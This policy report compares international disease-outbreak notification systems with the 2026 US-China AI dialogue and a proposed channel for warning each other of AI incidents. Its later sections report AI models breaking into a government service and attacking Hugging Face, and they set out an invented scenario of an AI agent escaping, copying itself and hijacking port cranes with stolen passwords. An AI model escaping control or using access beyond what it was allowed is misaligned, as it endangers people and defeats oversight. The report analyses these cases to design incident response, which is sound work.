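If the answer to at least two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours. The event need not be an infection. *IHR brief 2* explains that the duty covers events from any source, so a chemical leak could qualify. Four diseases skip the questions because even one case requires notification. The *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* lists them as smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. (This is the list that Gomez and colleagues imitated in their criteria for AI incidents.)

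Under the fourth question, officials have a stronger duty to report when other countries are more likely to close their borders or stop buying the affected country's food. The same risk makes it more tempting to wait, and the Regulations set no fine for doing so.

WHO staff also follow news reports and unofficial sources, so they can learn of an outbreak without waiting for the country concerned to report it. They can then ask the country's focal point to verify it, and the country must send a first reply within 24 hours. WHO's director-general, advised by a committee of experts, decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", a formal warning to all governments.

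The 48-hour limit is weaker than it sounds. It appears in an annex on the abilities that countries must develop, while the article on notification sets only a 24-hour limit that starts after an assessment. In a negotiating text from WHO (2023), Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding the 48 hours to that article, but the amended version published by the Council of the EU still omits it. Even under the proposals, the 48 hours would have started only when the focal point received the information, and a hospital doctor or a mayor could have known about the outbreak for weeks by then.

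Focal points may also need permission to notify WHO. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the British office to get approval from the health department first, even for a disease on the automatic list. The office has 24 hours from confirmation to get approval and notify WHO. It may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO while waiting for laboratory confirmation, so officials can talk to foreign colleagues before the government has formally committed itself to anything.

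### Mexico, April 2009

The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic was the first big test of the new rules. In *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues (2013) reconstructed the pandemic's first weeks from official documents, news reports and notes that two of them took at the time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 10 | A Canadian monitoring service tells WHO about respiratory illness in La Gloria, a Mexican town |
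| April 11 | WHO's regional office asks Mexico to verify the report |
| April 12 | Mexico's focal point confirms the illness and reports a potential international emergency |
| April 13 | The US and Canadian focal points receive Mexico's report |
| April 14 | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identifies an H1N1 virus of pig origin in a Californian child |
| April 16 | Officials from the three countries hold a conference call |
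| April 17 | The head of Mexico's reference laboratory asks a Canadian colleague for help |
| April 21 | The CDC issues an alert and notifies WHO |
| April 23 | Canadian and American laboratories find the same virus in Mexican samples |
| April 25 | WHO declares an emergency |

The formal procedure worked quickly. Mexico answered WHO within a day, on Easter Sunday, and its neighbours had the report a day later. But it was another 12 days before WHO declared an emergency, mostly because nobody knew that the illnesses in Mexico and California had the same cause.

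Mexican and American officials were talking within days, and their conference call on April 16 could have revealed the connection. The Mexicans were facing a severe illness that they had not tied to a known virus. The Americans had found a new virus, but it had not caused a severe outbreak and they did not mention it on the call. Zhang and colleagues consider this understandable, since a strange virus in one child at the end of the flu season was not obviously related to pneumonia in Mexico. Neither side had a reason to ask whether the two were linked.

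Celia Alpuche, who ran the Mexican laboratory, knew Frank Plummer, the head of Canada's national microbiology laboratory, from international work on health security, and valued his experience with SARS. Their staff conferred the following day and wrongly concluded that the illness was probably unrelated to influenza. But Mexico sent samples to Canada and the United States earlier than its usual protocol required, and the two countries' laboratories soon identified it as influenza. Alpuche's friendship with Plummer probably made it easier to ask for help, but the three governments also had a 2005 agreement on working together, and we can't know how much either would have helped without the other.

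Zhang and colleagues estimate that the global alert could have come about a week earlier at best, on April 18. By then Easter travellers had already carried the virus too far for anyone to contain it. They also think that without the new laboratories, agreements and reporting systems the alert could have come much later, though they can't say how much later. Two of the four researchers were Alpuche and Hugo López-Gatell, who was Mexico's focal point in 2009. Few outsiders could have described the calls in such detail, but the two were partly judging their own work when they concluded that officials solved the puzzle in reasonable time.

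### The rules since COVID-19

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024. They added a second, higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules at home. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The date for the few countries that had not accepted an earlier change to the timetable is September 19, 2026 (WHO, 2024). The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025 and left WHO the following January. American health officials can still call Mexico and Canada under separate arrangements, but they have lost many of the routine meetings where they would get to know colleagues from more distant countries.

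The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, deals mainly with preventing pandemics and distributing vaccines, tests and medicines. It leaves alerts to the Regulations and gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. Governments agreed not to open it for signature until they had adopted an annex on sharing virus samples and the products made from them, which negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

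### The Mekong network

Some neighbouring countries have gone further than the Regulations require and built networks in which local officials know each other. One of the oldest connects Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand, Vietnam and two Chinese provinces, Yunnan and Guangxi. Epidemiologists and policymakers proposed it at a meeting in Bangkok in 1999, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, and the six countries' health ministers signed an agreement in 2001.

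*Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance (MBDS)* (Phommasack, Jiraphongsa and colleagues, 2013) describes a network in which health officials on the two sides of a border crossing exchange figures every day for diseases such as cholera and SARS, every week for measles and dengue, and every month for malaria. These exchanges are much more useful practice than the test messages on a military hotline, because the figures are real and sometimes call for action. Leadership rotates every year, and members decide by consensus. Sharing information about outbreaks was difficult for the first three years and became much more common as members came to trust each other. All the founding leaders were still active a decade later.

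The network's best-documented emergency began in February 2007, when Laos had its first human case of H5N1 avian influenza. A hospital in Vientiane admitted the patient on February 15 and transferred them across the Thai border to Nong Khai two days later. On February 19, the Lao response team told the Thai provincial health office about the transfer. The two countries' teams started a joint investigation and took samples on February 20, and a Thai laboratory found the virus the next day. The Lao health ministry announced the case on February 27.

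A patient with a suspected dangerous infection had been in Thailand for two days before the Lao team warned the Thai health office. After the call, the two teams began working together within a day, without a formal agreement covering the investigation. Thai officials knew of the suspected case eight days before the public did. This is good evidence that counterparts who already know each other can start work without first having to persuade each other. But most of the account's writers worked for the network, its member ministries or the Rockefeller Foundation, and the account does not describe a similar case between teams that didn't know each other.

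The network looked less effective in the 2009 pandemic. Moore and Dausey (2011), in *Response to the 2009-H1N1 influenza pandemic in the Mekong Basin*, surveyed its national and provincial coordinators in mid-2009 and again after the pandemic. In the first survey, Cambodia and Laos reported sharing information with other members while the known cases were still in the Americas. Vietnam said it began sharing when the virus reached the region, and Myanmar said it began when the virus reached Myanmar. The two Chinese provinces had not yet shared any information.

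In the second survey, the coordinators rated from 1 to 5 how much various factors had contributed to their success. National and local pandemic plans averaged 4.6, political leadership 4.4, and the network's founding agreement 3.4. Thailand, which hosts the network's secretariat, gave every item about the network a 1. Moore and Dausey found this spread "somewhat troubling". The ratings are the opinions of seven people, and H1N1 was a hard test for a border network because the virus arrived mostly by air from other continents. Thailand also had the most experience in the region, so it may have needed its neighbours least.

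Having a list of contacts also doesn't guarantee regular contact. By 2012 the network had designated 25 pairs of border sites, of which 20 were working on at least one side. *Local cross-border disease surveillance and control* (Moore and Dausey, 2015) reports answers from 15 site managers. All of them kept a list of contacts across the border, but only 57% of those who answered the question had met managers from another site in the previous six months. They rated coordination with their counterparts 2.9 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.9 for reporting within their own country.

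### Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian Authority

A network between governments in conflict is closer to the problem that the United States and China face. In November 2002, during the second Palestinian uprising, two organisations based in Washington brought Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian health officials and academics together to discuss infectious disease. *Enhanced Surveillance for Detection and Management of Infectious Diseases* (Leventhal, Ramlawi and colleagues, 2013) describes the consortium that followed. Its members started with *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning. They trained together, bought the same laboratory equipment and agreed on how to test samples. *Salmonella* was a sensible first subject because it crosses borders in food and nobody suspects the other side of using it as a weapon.

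The consortium also fills a gap in the formal system. WHO places Israel in its European region and the other two members in its Eastern Mediterranean region, and the Palestinian Authority is not a party to the Regulations. Using only official channels, a Palestinian official could have reached a nearby Israeli laboratory only indirectly.

H5N1 avian influenza tested these contacts in 2006. Turkey had reported infected poultry in October 2005, and that December senior health and agriculture officials met in Istanbul, compared their plans and named the people who would take calls. The sequence the following March was fast:

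| Date in March 2006 | Event | Contact with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Israel confirms H5N1 in turkeys near Gaza | Israeli officials phone the named Palestinian and Jordanian contacts "immediately" |
| 22 | An Israeli laboratory finds H5N1 in samples from Gaza | Officials meet at the Gaza crossing the same day and arrange supplies |
| 24 | Jordan reports H5N1 in backyard turkeys | Jordanian officials inform the other two "promptly" |
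| 27 | Outbreaks continue in Israel and Gaza | All three meet in Jerusalem |

Israel sent supplies to Gaza, including protective equipment, antiviral tablets and poison for killing infected flocks. Authorities killed about 1.2 million birds in Israel, 600,000 in Gaza and 20,000 in Jordan. All four people in Israel with suspected infections tested negative. The month was a very difficult one politically, because Hamas had won the Palestinian election in January and was about to take office.

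Leventhal and colleagues, most of them officials or researchers from the three sides, believe that their cooperation "significantly thwarted" the threat. They give days but not hours, so readers cannot tell how fast "immediately" was. The culling probably did the most to stop the virus. Egyptian health officials had made the same contacts at the Istanbul meeting, but H5N1 still became established in Egypt's poultry. Families keep much of that poultry at home, where inspectors have trouble finding it, and the contacts could not change this practice.

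On April 27, 2009, two days after WHO declared the H1N1 emergency, the consortium's members held an emergency conference call. They met in East Jerusalem on May 1 and agreed on airport screening, testing and what to tell the public. They then exchanged daily case counts until July 16. Jordan and the Palestinian Authority found their first cases in mid-June, about six weeks after the meeting. By then the members had also rehearsed a pandemic together, so it is impossible to separate the effects of their contacts from those of the exercises.

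### How long outbreaks go unnoticed

Larger studies avoid the problem of officials describing their own successes, although they measure something less direct. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) used WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009 to estimate when each outbreak began, when it was discovered and when the public first heard of it. According to Zhang and colleagues, who summarise the results for 281 outbreaks, the median time to discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 in 2009, and the median time to public disclosure fell from 40 days to 19.

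Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, added 66 outbreaks from 2010 to 2014 to an earlier dataset, for a total of 347. Over the whole period, the median outbreak was detected after 20 days and became public after 32. These times varied widely between regions.

| WHO region | Median days to discovery | Median days to public disclosure |
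|---|---|---|
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 26 | 39 |
| Europe | 20 | 31 |
| Americas | 18 | 23 |
| South-East Asia | 13 | 15 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |

Both teams express progress as the yearly change in the chance that an outbreak still undiscovered or undisclosed on a given day will be discovered or disclosed that day. In the first study, this chance rose by 7.3% a year for discovery and 6.2% for public disclosure. With the later outbreaks included, the yearly increases were 5.5% and 2.5%, so progress slowed, particularly in telling the public.

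The daily chance of discovery was 84% higher for outbreaks after June 2007, when the Regulations took effect, than for earlier ones, but the timing does not show that the Regulations caused the increase. Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other years as the dividing line and found the biggest difference, 101%, with 2005. Governments had adopted the new rules in May 2005, so some may have begun to prepare before they had to. But the SARS epidemic had frightened governments two years earlier, and websites that collect outbreak news were spreading at the same time, so either could also explain the change.

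The Regulations also had no clear effect on disclosure, even though they are largely about telling other countries. The improvement after June 2007 was small enough to be due to chance. Part of the reason may be that the researchers measured public announcements, which can come long after a private warning. They would have dated the disclosure of the 2007 Lao case to the announcement or the first news report, even though Thai officials had known earlier.

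Political systems may explain some of the remaining delay. Kluberg and colleagues sorted outbreaks by how democratic the country was that year. In the most democratic quarter, the median time to discovery was 17 days and the median time to disclosure was 23, a gap of about 6 days. In the least democratic quarter, the medians were 10 and 32.5 days, a gap of more than 22. This is what one would expect if officials in authoritarian states often know about an outbreak but lack permission to say so. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers saw no noteworthy trend across all four groups and the kinds of disease may have differed.

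All these figures rely on WHO's reports, which leave out any outbreak that nobody noticed or that WHO did not publish. The figures also make a year with many African outbreaks look slow, even if every region has improved.

Later research has timed the individual steps in handling an outbreak. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* finds that countries there became faster at detecting outbreaks between 2017 and 2019 but slower at notifying others of them. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) examines 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The target allows seven days to detect an event, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the first response. Countries met the detection target in 54% of events, the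 notification target in 71%, the response target in 49% and all three in 27%.

Notification was the quickest step, with a median of less than a day. In this study, notification means telling a health authority in the same country. Most of the obstacles to detection were in communities and clinics, where health workers often did not suspect the disease. Better contacts abroad would rarely have removed these obstacles. The countries also chose which events to include, so the percentages do not describe outbreaks in general. WHO has since adopted the target, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, so more countries will probably start recording these dates.

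*Data quality and timeliness of outbreak reporting system among countries* (Lawpoolsri, Kaewkungwal and colleagues, 2018) covers records of 2,087 outbreaks from four members of the Mekong network between 2010 and 2015. The records had fields for the dates of the first symptoms, the report to the ministry, the public announcement and the report to WHO, though Laos and Myanmar left the WHO field entirely blank. No field recorded when a country told its neighbour. After more than a decade of cooperation, the network could not have used these data to show whether it had made cross-border warnings faster.

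### COVID-19: the first weeks

By the end of 2019, China had a focal point, American and Chinese disease specialists had worked together for years, and the heads of several national health agencies knew each other. On December 30, the health commission in Wuhan sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, which leaked online within hours. The next day the commission posted a statement about 27 cases on its website, where WHO's office in China found it. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for more information on January 1 and received it on January 3, after the 24 hours that the Regulations allow for a first reply.

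WHO therefore got its first warning from a public website. The focal point system still had some value, because WHO knew whom to ask and China answered. It worked less well for Taiwan, which is not a WHO member. Taiwanese officials emailed WHO on December 31 to ask about the cases and mentioned that patients were in isolation. They later argued that any health professional would have understood this as a warning that the disease could spread between people. WHO replied that the email contained no such warning.

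Officials also shared news through personal contacts. George Gao, the Chinese disease control chief who had taken part in Event 201, spoke to Robert Redfield, the director of the US CDC, in the first days of January. Redfield offered to send American specialists, but none joined an official mission to China until the WHO mission in mid-February. Gao could tell Redfield about the outbreak but evidently couldn't let Redfield's staff into the country. Gao's own position was also weak, since he reportedly learned about the outbreak from the leaked notices.

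The United States had weakened its side of the relationship. Reuters reported that an American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency had left in July 2019, after learning that Washington was ending the post. An adviser in that post might have heard rumours in December, but would have had the same difficulty as Gao if local officials were withholding information from the national agency.

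The clearest case of a personal contact getting past a political obstacle was the release of the virus's genome, which laboratories abroad needed to design reliable tests. On January 3 China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish information about the virus without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai had a complete sequence by January 5. On January 11 Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, persuaded Zhang by phone to release it online. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. China shared official sequences through WHO on January 12, so the measurable gain was about a day, although the official release might have taken longer without Zhang's.

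Chinese authorities were slower to release information about how the disease spread. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials on January 14 that the situation was severe and that the disease might be spreading between people. On January 20, the public learned that it was. Wuhan's mayor later said on state television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. Working contacts with foreign officials would not have removed that requirement.

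WHO's emergency committee split on January 22 and 23, 2020, over whether to declare an emergency, and WHO declared one on January 30, a month after the first notices. Many governments then did little, even though officials abroad had the genome, working tests and a formal alarm. An independent panel that reviewed the response at WHO members' request called February a lost month. The delay in the country with the outbreak was followed by a delay in the countries receiving the warning, whose leaders were not yet ready to close schools or restrict travel in response.

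The regional networks had little chance to help at the start. Wuhan is in Hubei province, outside the Mekong network. The Israeli, Jordanian and Palestinian consortium became useful later. *Review of Israel’s action and response during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes it as a trusted way for experts to share case figures, laboratory methods and experience with vaccines. The review comes from one of the three sides and does not report how quickly this information arrived.

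### Preparedness scores and trust

Before COVID-19, governments and researchers had scored countries on how ready they were for an epidemic. The Joint External Evaluation, which WHO developed with partners, rates a country's laboratories, staff and plans. The Global Health Security Index, from American researchers, rates similar things and ranked the United States first in 2019.

In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared countries' preparedness scores with estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted for differences such as the age of the population. Countries with higher scores did not have meaningfully lower infection rates or death rates among those infected. Countries where people trusted the government, and especially where they trusted each other, had fewer infections. If that link is causal, the researchers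 estimated, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level could have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%, and doing the same for trust between people could have reduced them by about 40%.

Ledesma and colleagues disputed the result about scores in 2023, arguing that countries often undercounted COVID-19 deaths and that poorly prepared countries undercounted them most. They used age-adjusted estimates of all deaths above the normal level and found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index did better. Several of them had helped produce the index, so they had an interest in the answer, but their correction for missing deaths is reasonable. Bochner and colleagues object that such scores record what a country has rather than how its system performs under pressure, since a country can have an excellent laboratory but a health minister who ignores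 its results.

The 2022 study is only indirect evidence about contacts between officials. It measured trust with surveys that asked ordinary people about their own government and fellow citizens. People who trust them are probably more willing to stay at home or get vaccinated, but that doesn't show whether a Chinese epidemiologist believes an American one. The outcome was infections over 21 months, which a few days gained or lost in January 2020 would have affected much less than what each government did afterwards. The scores mostly measure what a country can do at home. They don't count how many foreign counterparts its officials could have called on December 31, 2019, or how many of those would have been free to answer.

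## The US-China dialogue and incident channel on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They had previously held one official meeting on AI, in May 2024. Since September, neither government has publicly explained who would receive an alert, which events would call for one, or what the recipient should do next.

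### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames the poor result on the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

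The Chinese delegation may have had more technical knowledge than that account suggests. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation, but the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator also took part. In this reading, Beijing mainly wanted the talks to steady the overall relationship, as climate talks once had, while Washington wanted to manage specific risks. American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials objected to restrictions on chips. The two sides issued separate statements and announced no joint project.

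Six months after the Geneva talks, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China credits the talks with producing that agreement. They may have helped, but Jake Sullivan has said the agreement took more than a year to negotiate, so the negotiations would have begun before Geneva.

MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a model for later understandings. In their view, neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, so they had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement. That approach is harder to apply to an incident channel. A government can keep humans in charge of its own weapons without the other's cooperation, but an alert is useless unless someone in the other country receives it and understands it.

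### Mythos and the return to talks

The governments had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks, but the dialogue lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. A former official quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had urged the incoming officials to continue it and found them "far more laissez-faire" about AI. When the two countries did talk, they mainly discussed chips and computing power.

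On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It did not release the model to the public but gave selected organisations access to protect their own systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials therefore knew that an American company had a model that might help someone break into their networks, but they could not test it.

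*Fears of an AI breakthrough* cites American officials who said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh also connect it with a US executive order that strengthened government oversight of the most advanced models.

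Even before Anthropic announced Mythos, some Chinese experts wanted the talks to resume. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving official dialogue, according to AI Safety in China. Mythos therefore probably explains the change in Washington better than it explains Beijing's willingness to talk. Trump and Xi also expected to meet several times in 2026, which may have helped because their officials needed things for them to announce.

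### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited China from May 13 to 15. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The first American confirmation came in television interviews. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and suggested that talks could begin within four to eight weeks.

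That period ended in mid-July without any announced talks. On July 21 Reuters reported that the governments planned to meet in September, with Bessent leading the American delegation. Quartz (2026) noted that these would be the first official AI talks under Trump, so any earlier contact was presumably informal.

On September 20 Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American and Chinese economic officials discussed an AI communication channel that day, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). A Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. So officials who normally negotiate over tariffs were preparing an arrangement for AI emergencies. It helps that they know each other and have access to their leaders, but they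 could also trade concessions on AI for gains in other disputes.

The leaders met in Washington on September 24. A day later, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Berkowitz records that the White House published its list of results late that night. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the text, the countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and planned to hold the next exchange by November. The promise of an incident channel took up one sentence, while the 1963 hotline agreement specified how many printing machines each side would receive.

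The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was just as brief. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes it as one page with few details. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, was still encouraged by its emphasis on contacts below leader level, which could outlast Trump's warm relationship with Xi.

### November in Shenzhen

In a November 10 speech on the agenda, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the agreement did not list these subjects.

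Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

The next day Bessent announced a more ambitious result, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he also described the promise as covering "major military actions" and the launch of a major operation. If a general ordered an operation and an AI system then chose its targets alone, that would break the first version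 of the promise but might satisfy the last.

Any of the three would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese account attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

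It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. The Korea Times took the September text to refer to the leaders' meeting. If so, the governments kept their promise, though the leaders may have discussed AI for only a few minutes. But the Chinese statement in September pointed to a dialogue specifically about AI. Public accounts of the Shenzhen summit do not mention a separate session, though officials may have held one privately.

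| Question | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did the November exchange take place? | The leaders discussed AI, but a separate session has not been confirmed |
| Who leads for the United States? | Bessent, according to reports in July |
| Who leads for China? | Not announced; He Lifeng met Bessent in September |
| Who would staff the channel? | Not announced |
| What would trigger an alert? | A "serious" incident, with no public definition |
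| What must the recipient do? | Not announced |

The governments may have settled some of these points in private. If not, their next obvious chance is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. But leaders can settle only part of it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further action.

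### The design from IAPS

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, has suggested answers to several of the open questions. Elmgren and Koh published provisional recommendations after the May summit, and Elmgren and Sarah Godek later proposed a standing dialogue with four functions. Officials would agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents, and routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and domestic rules. They would write procedures for notifying each other of an incident, and afterwards they would consult and review what had happened.

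Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group with military and non-military subgroups, and the governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Godek and Elmgren based this structure on the 1998 agreement for regular US-Chinese military talks on safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both governments see some value in attending. Because China cancelled those talks in 2022, the precedent is more useful for restarting a dialogue than for protecting one.

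Military AI problems in the physical world, such as an autonomous craft that has lost contact with its operators, would go through existing defence channels. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the incident channel, because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political disputes. In one version of their plan, the State Department would lead for the United States. It already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and could set up a similar centre for AI, with a deputy director from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would supply technical knowledge and contacts with AI companies.

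Elmgren and Koh suggest that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) take part for China. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart. CAC, the internet regulator, oversees security assessments of AI models before release. It has technical expertise that the ministry lacks and is close to senior leaders, and Elmgren and Koh hope it could pass a notice to specialists without first sending it up the political chain. They also consider making CAC the lead. CAC is both a state body and a Communist Party organ, and they recommend that it take part as a state body.

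Bessent's role suggests the governments have started with a different approach. A Treasury secretary can get a decision from the president, but the Treasury does not test AI models or run a watch centre for incidents. The State Department and CAISI could still do the daily work under Treasury leadership, if someone gave them that job.

IAPS envisions at least three kinds of message: routine exchanges to keep the staff in practice, urgent notices to warn of an incident under way, and later consultations to help both sides learn from it. (Elmgren and Koh also propose three tiers of use, but their preview does not define them.) They prefer "notification" to "reporting" because companies report to regulators, whereas each government would decide for itself what to send. Messages would contain technical facts. Officials would not use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue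 about AI policy.

Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is misused or tampered with, and so endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

The IAPS threshold is high. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. A month later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Both incidents would probably fall below the threshold, since neither is known to have endangered lives or required a large-scale response. Similar break-ins in China would then be left to routine exchanges, which would spare duty officers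 many minor alerts. But if those exchanges were monthly, Beijing might not learn of an escaped American model until weeks later.

### A hypothetical incident, from detection to review

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in September when it escapes and copies itself to rented servers in three countries. It uses stolen passwords to take over more machines, including computers that control cranes at a Chinese port. Every detail here is invented.

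At 7 a.m. in Washington, the company's staff notice unusual traffic. They phone CAISI at 9, although no federal rule requires them to. CAISI's testers know the model from pre-release evaluations, and they spend two hours with the company confirming that it has escaped. Cranes have stopped or moved without warning at several ports, so the event endangers workers and needs a large response. CAISI advises the State Department that the event meets the threshold.

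At noon a State Department officer sends a notice in a format the two governments agreed on earlier. It gives the type of system, the time of detection, the addresses of known servers, what the agent has done, what the company has tried, and what nobody yet knows. It leaves out the model's weights and code, and the flaw that allowed the agent to escape.

By then it is midnight in Beijing. The foreign ministry's duty officer confirms receipt and forwards the notice to CAC. Engineers at the port have been dealing with stopped cranes all evening and suspect an American attack. They search their logs for the addresses and find two. CAC then asks how the agent copies itself and whether shutting down one machine will warn the others. A full answer could help someone attack American systems, so CAISI needs approval from the company and the government before it replies.

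The channel is only for communication, so each country acts under its own authority. The port isolates its computers, and the company asks cloud providers to shut down the servers. If the two governments wanted these steps to happen at the same time, their leaders would have to arrange that separately.

A few weeks later, officials from both countries compare timelines. They find that CAC lost an hour because the notice gave times in Washington's time zone, and they change the format. They also ask why two hours passed between the company's discovery and its call to CAISI. Since the channel imposes no duties, Chinese officials can ask about the delay but cannot demand that the United States require faster reporting.

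The most difficult moment comes at midnight. Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by governments through other channels, but nobody in Beijing yet knows whether the attack is one. Chinese officials most want to hear that Washington did not order it, but that assurance comes close to the question of blame, which the channel excludes. The rules could let each government describe its own conduct but not accuse the other. Beijing might still suspect a cover story, but the server addresses would give its engineers something to check, unlike a bare denial.

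### Chips, secrets, false alerts and silence

Elmgren and Koh call a voluntary channel one of the cheapest tools available to either government. Its financial cost is surely low, since it needs only some trained staff, a secure link and an agreed form. Elmgren and Koh also point to dangers that both countries share, such as criminals using stolen models and systems escaping their developers' control. The sceptics worry more about political drawbacks.

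China might demand something in return for taking part, such as access to better chips. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that it has asked for concessions before joining earlier arrangements. They argue that a government that expects to benefit has less reason to hold out for them, and they see signs of similar concern in both governments. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control".

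The two governments could gain unequally from the channel even if they feared AI equally. Both want to receive warnings, but sending one reveals a failure. American companies build most of the strongest models, so the United States might send more warnings than it received, and could then be the one to ask for something in return.

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls out of the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls, agrees that the two subjects should stay separate. The November summit gives this view a little support. The two leaders still discussed AI three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on November 16. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip disputes remained unresolved. But it was easy for Xi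 to use friendly words, and a better test would be whether Chinese staff kept answering routine messages after a new restriction.

An alert could also leak sensitive information, such as how a model gets past its safeguards or that a port has weak defences. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal such details. A voluntary channel allows this because the sender chooses what to include. In an emergency, however, the withheld details may be the ones the other country needs.

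Some American supporters make the problem worse by presenting the talks as a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials expect the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may win votes in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to say little.

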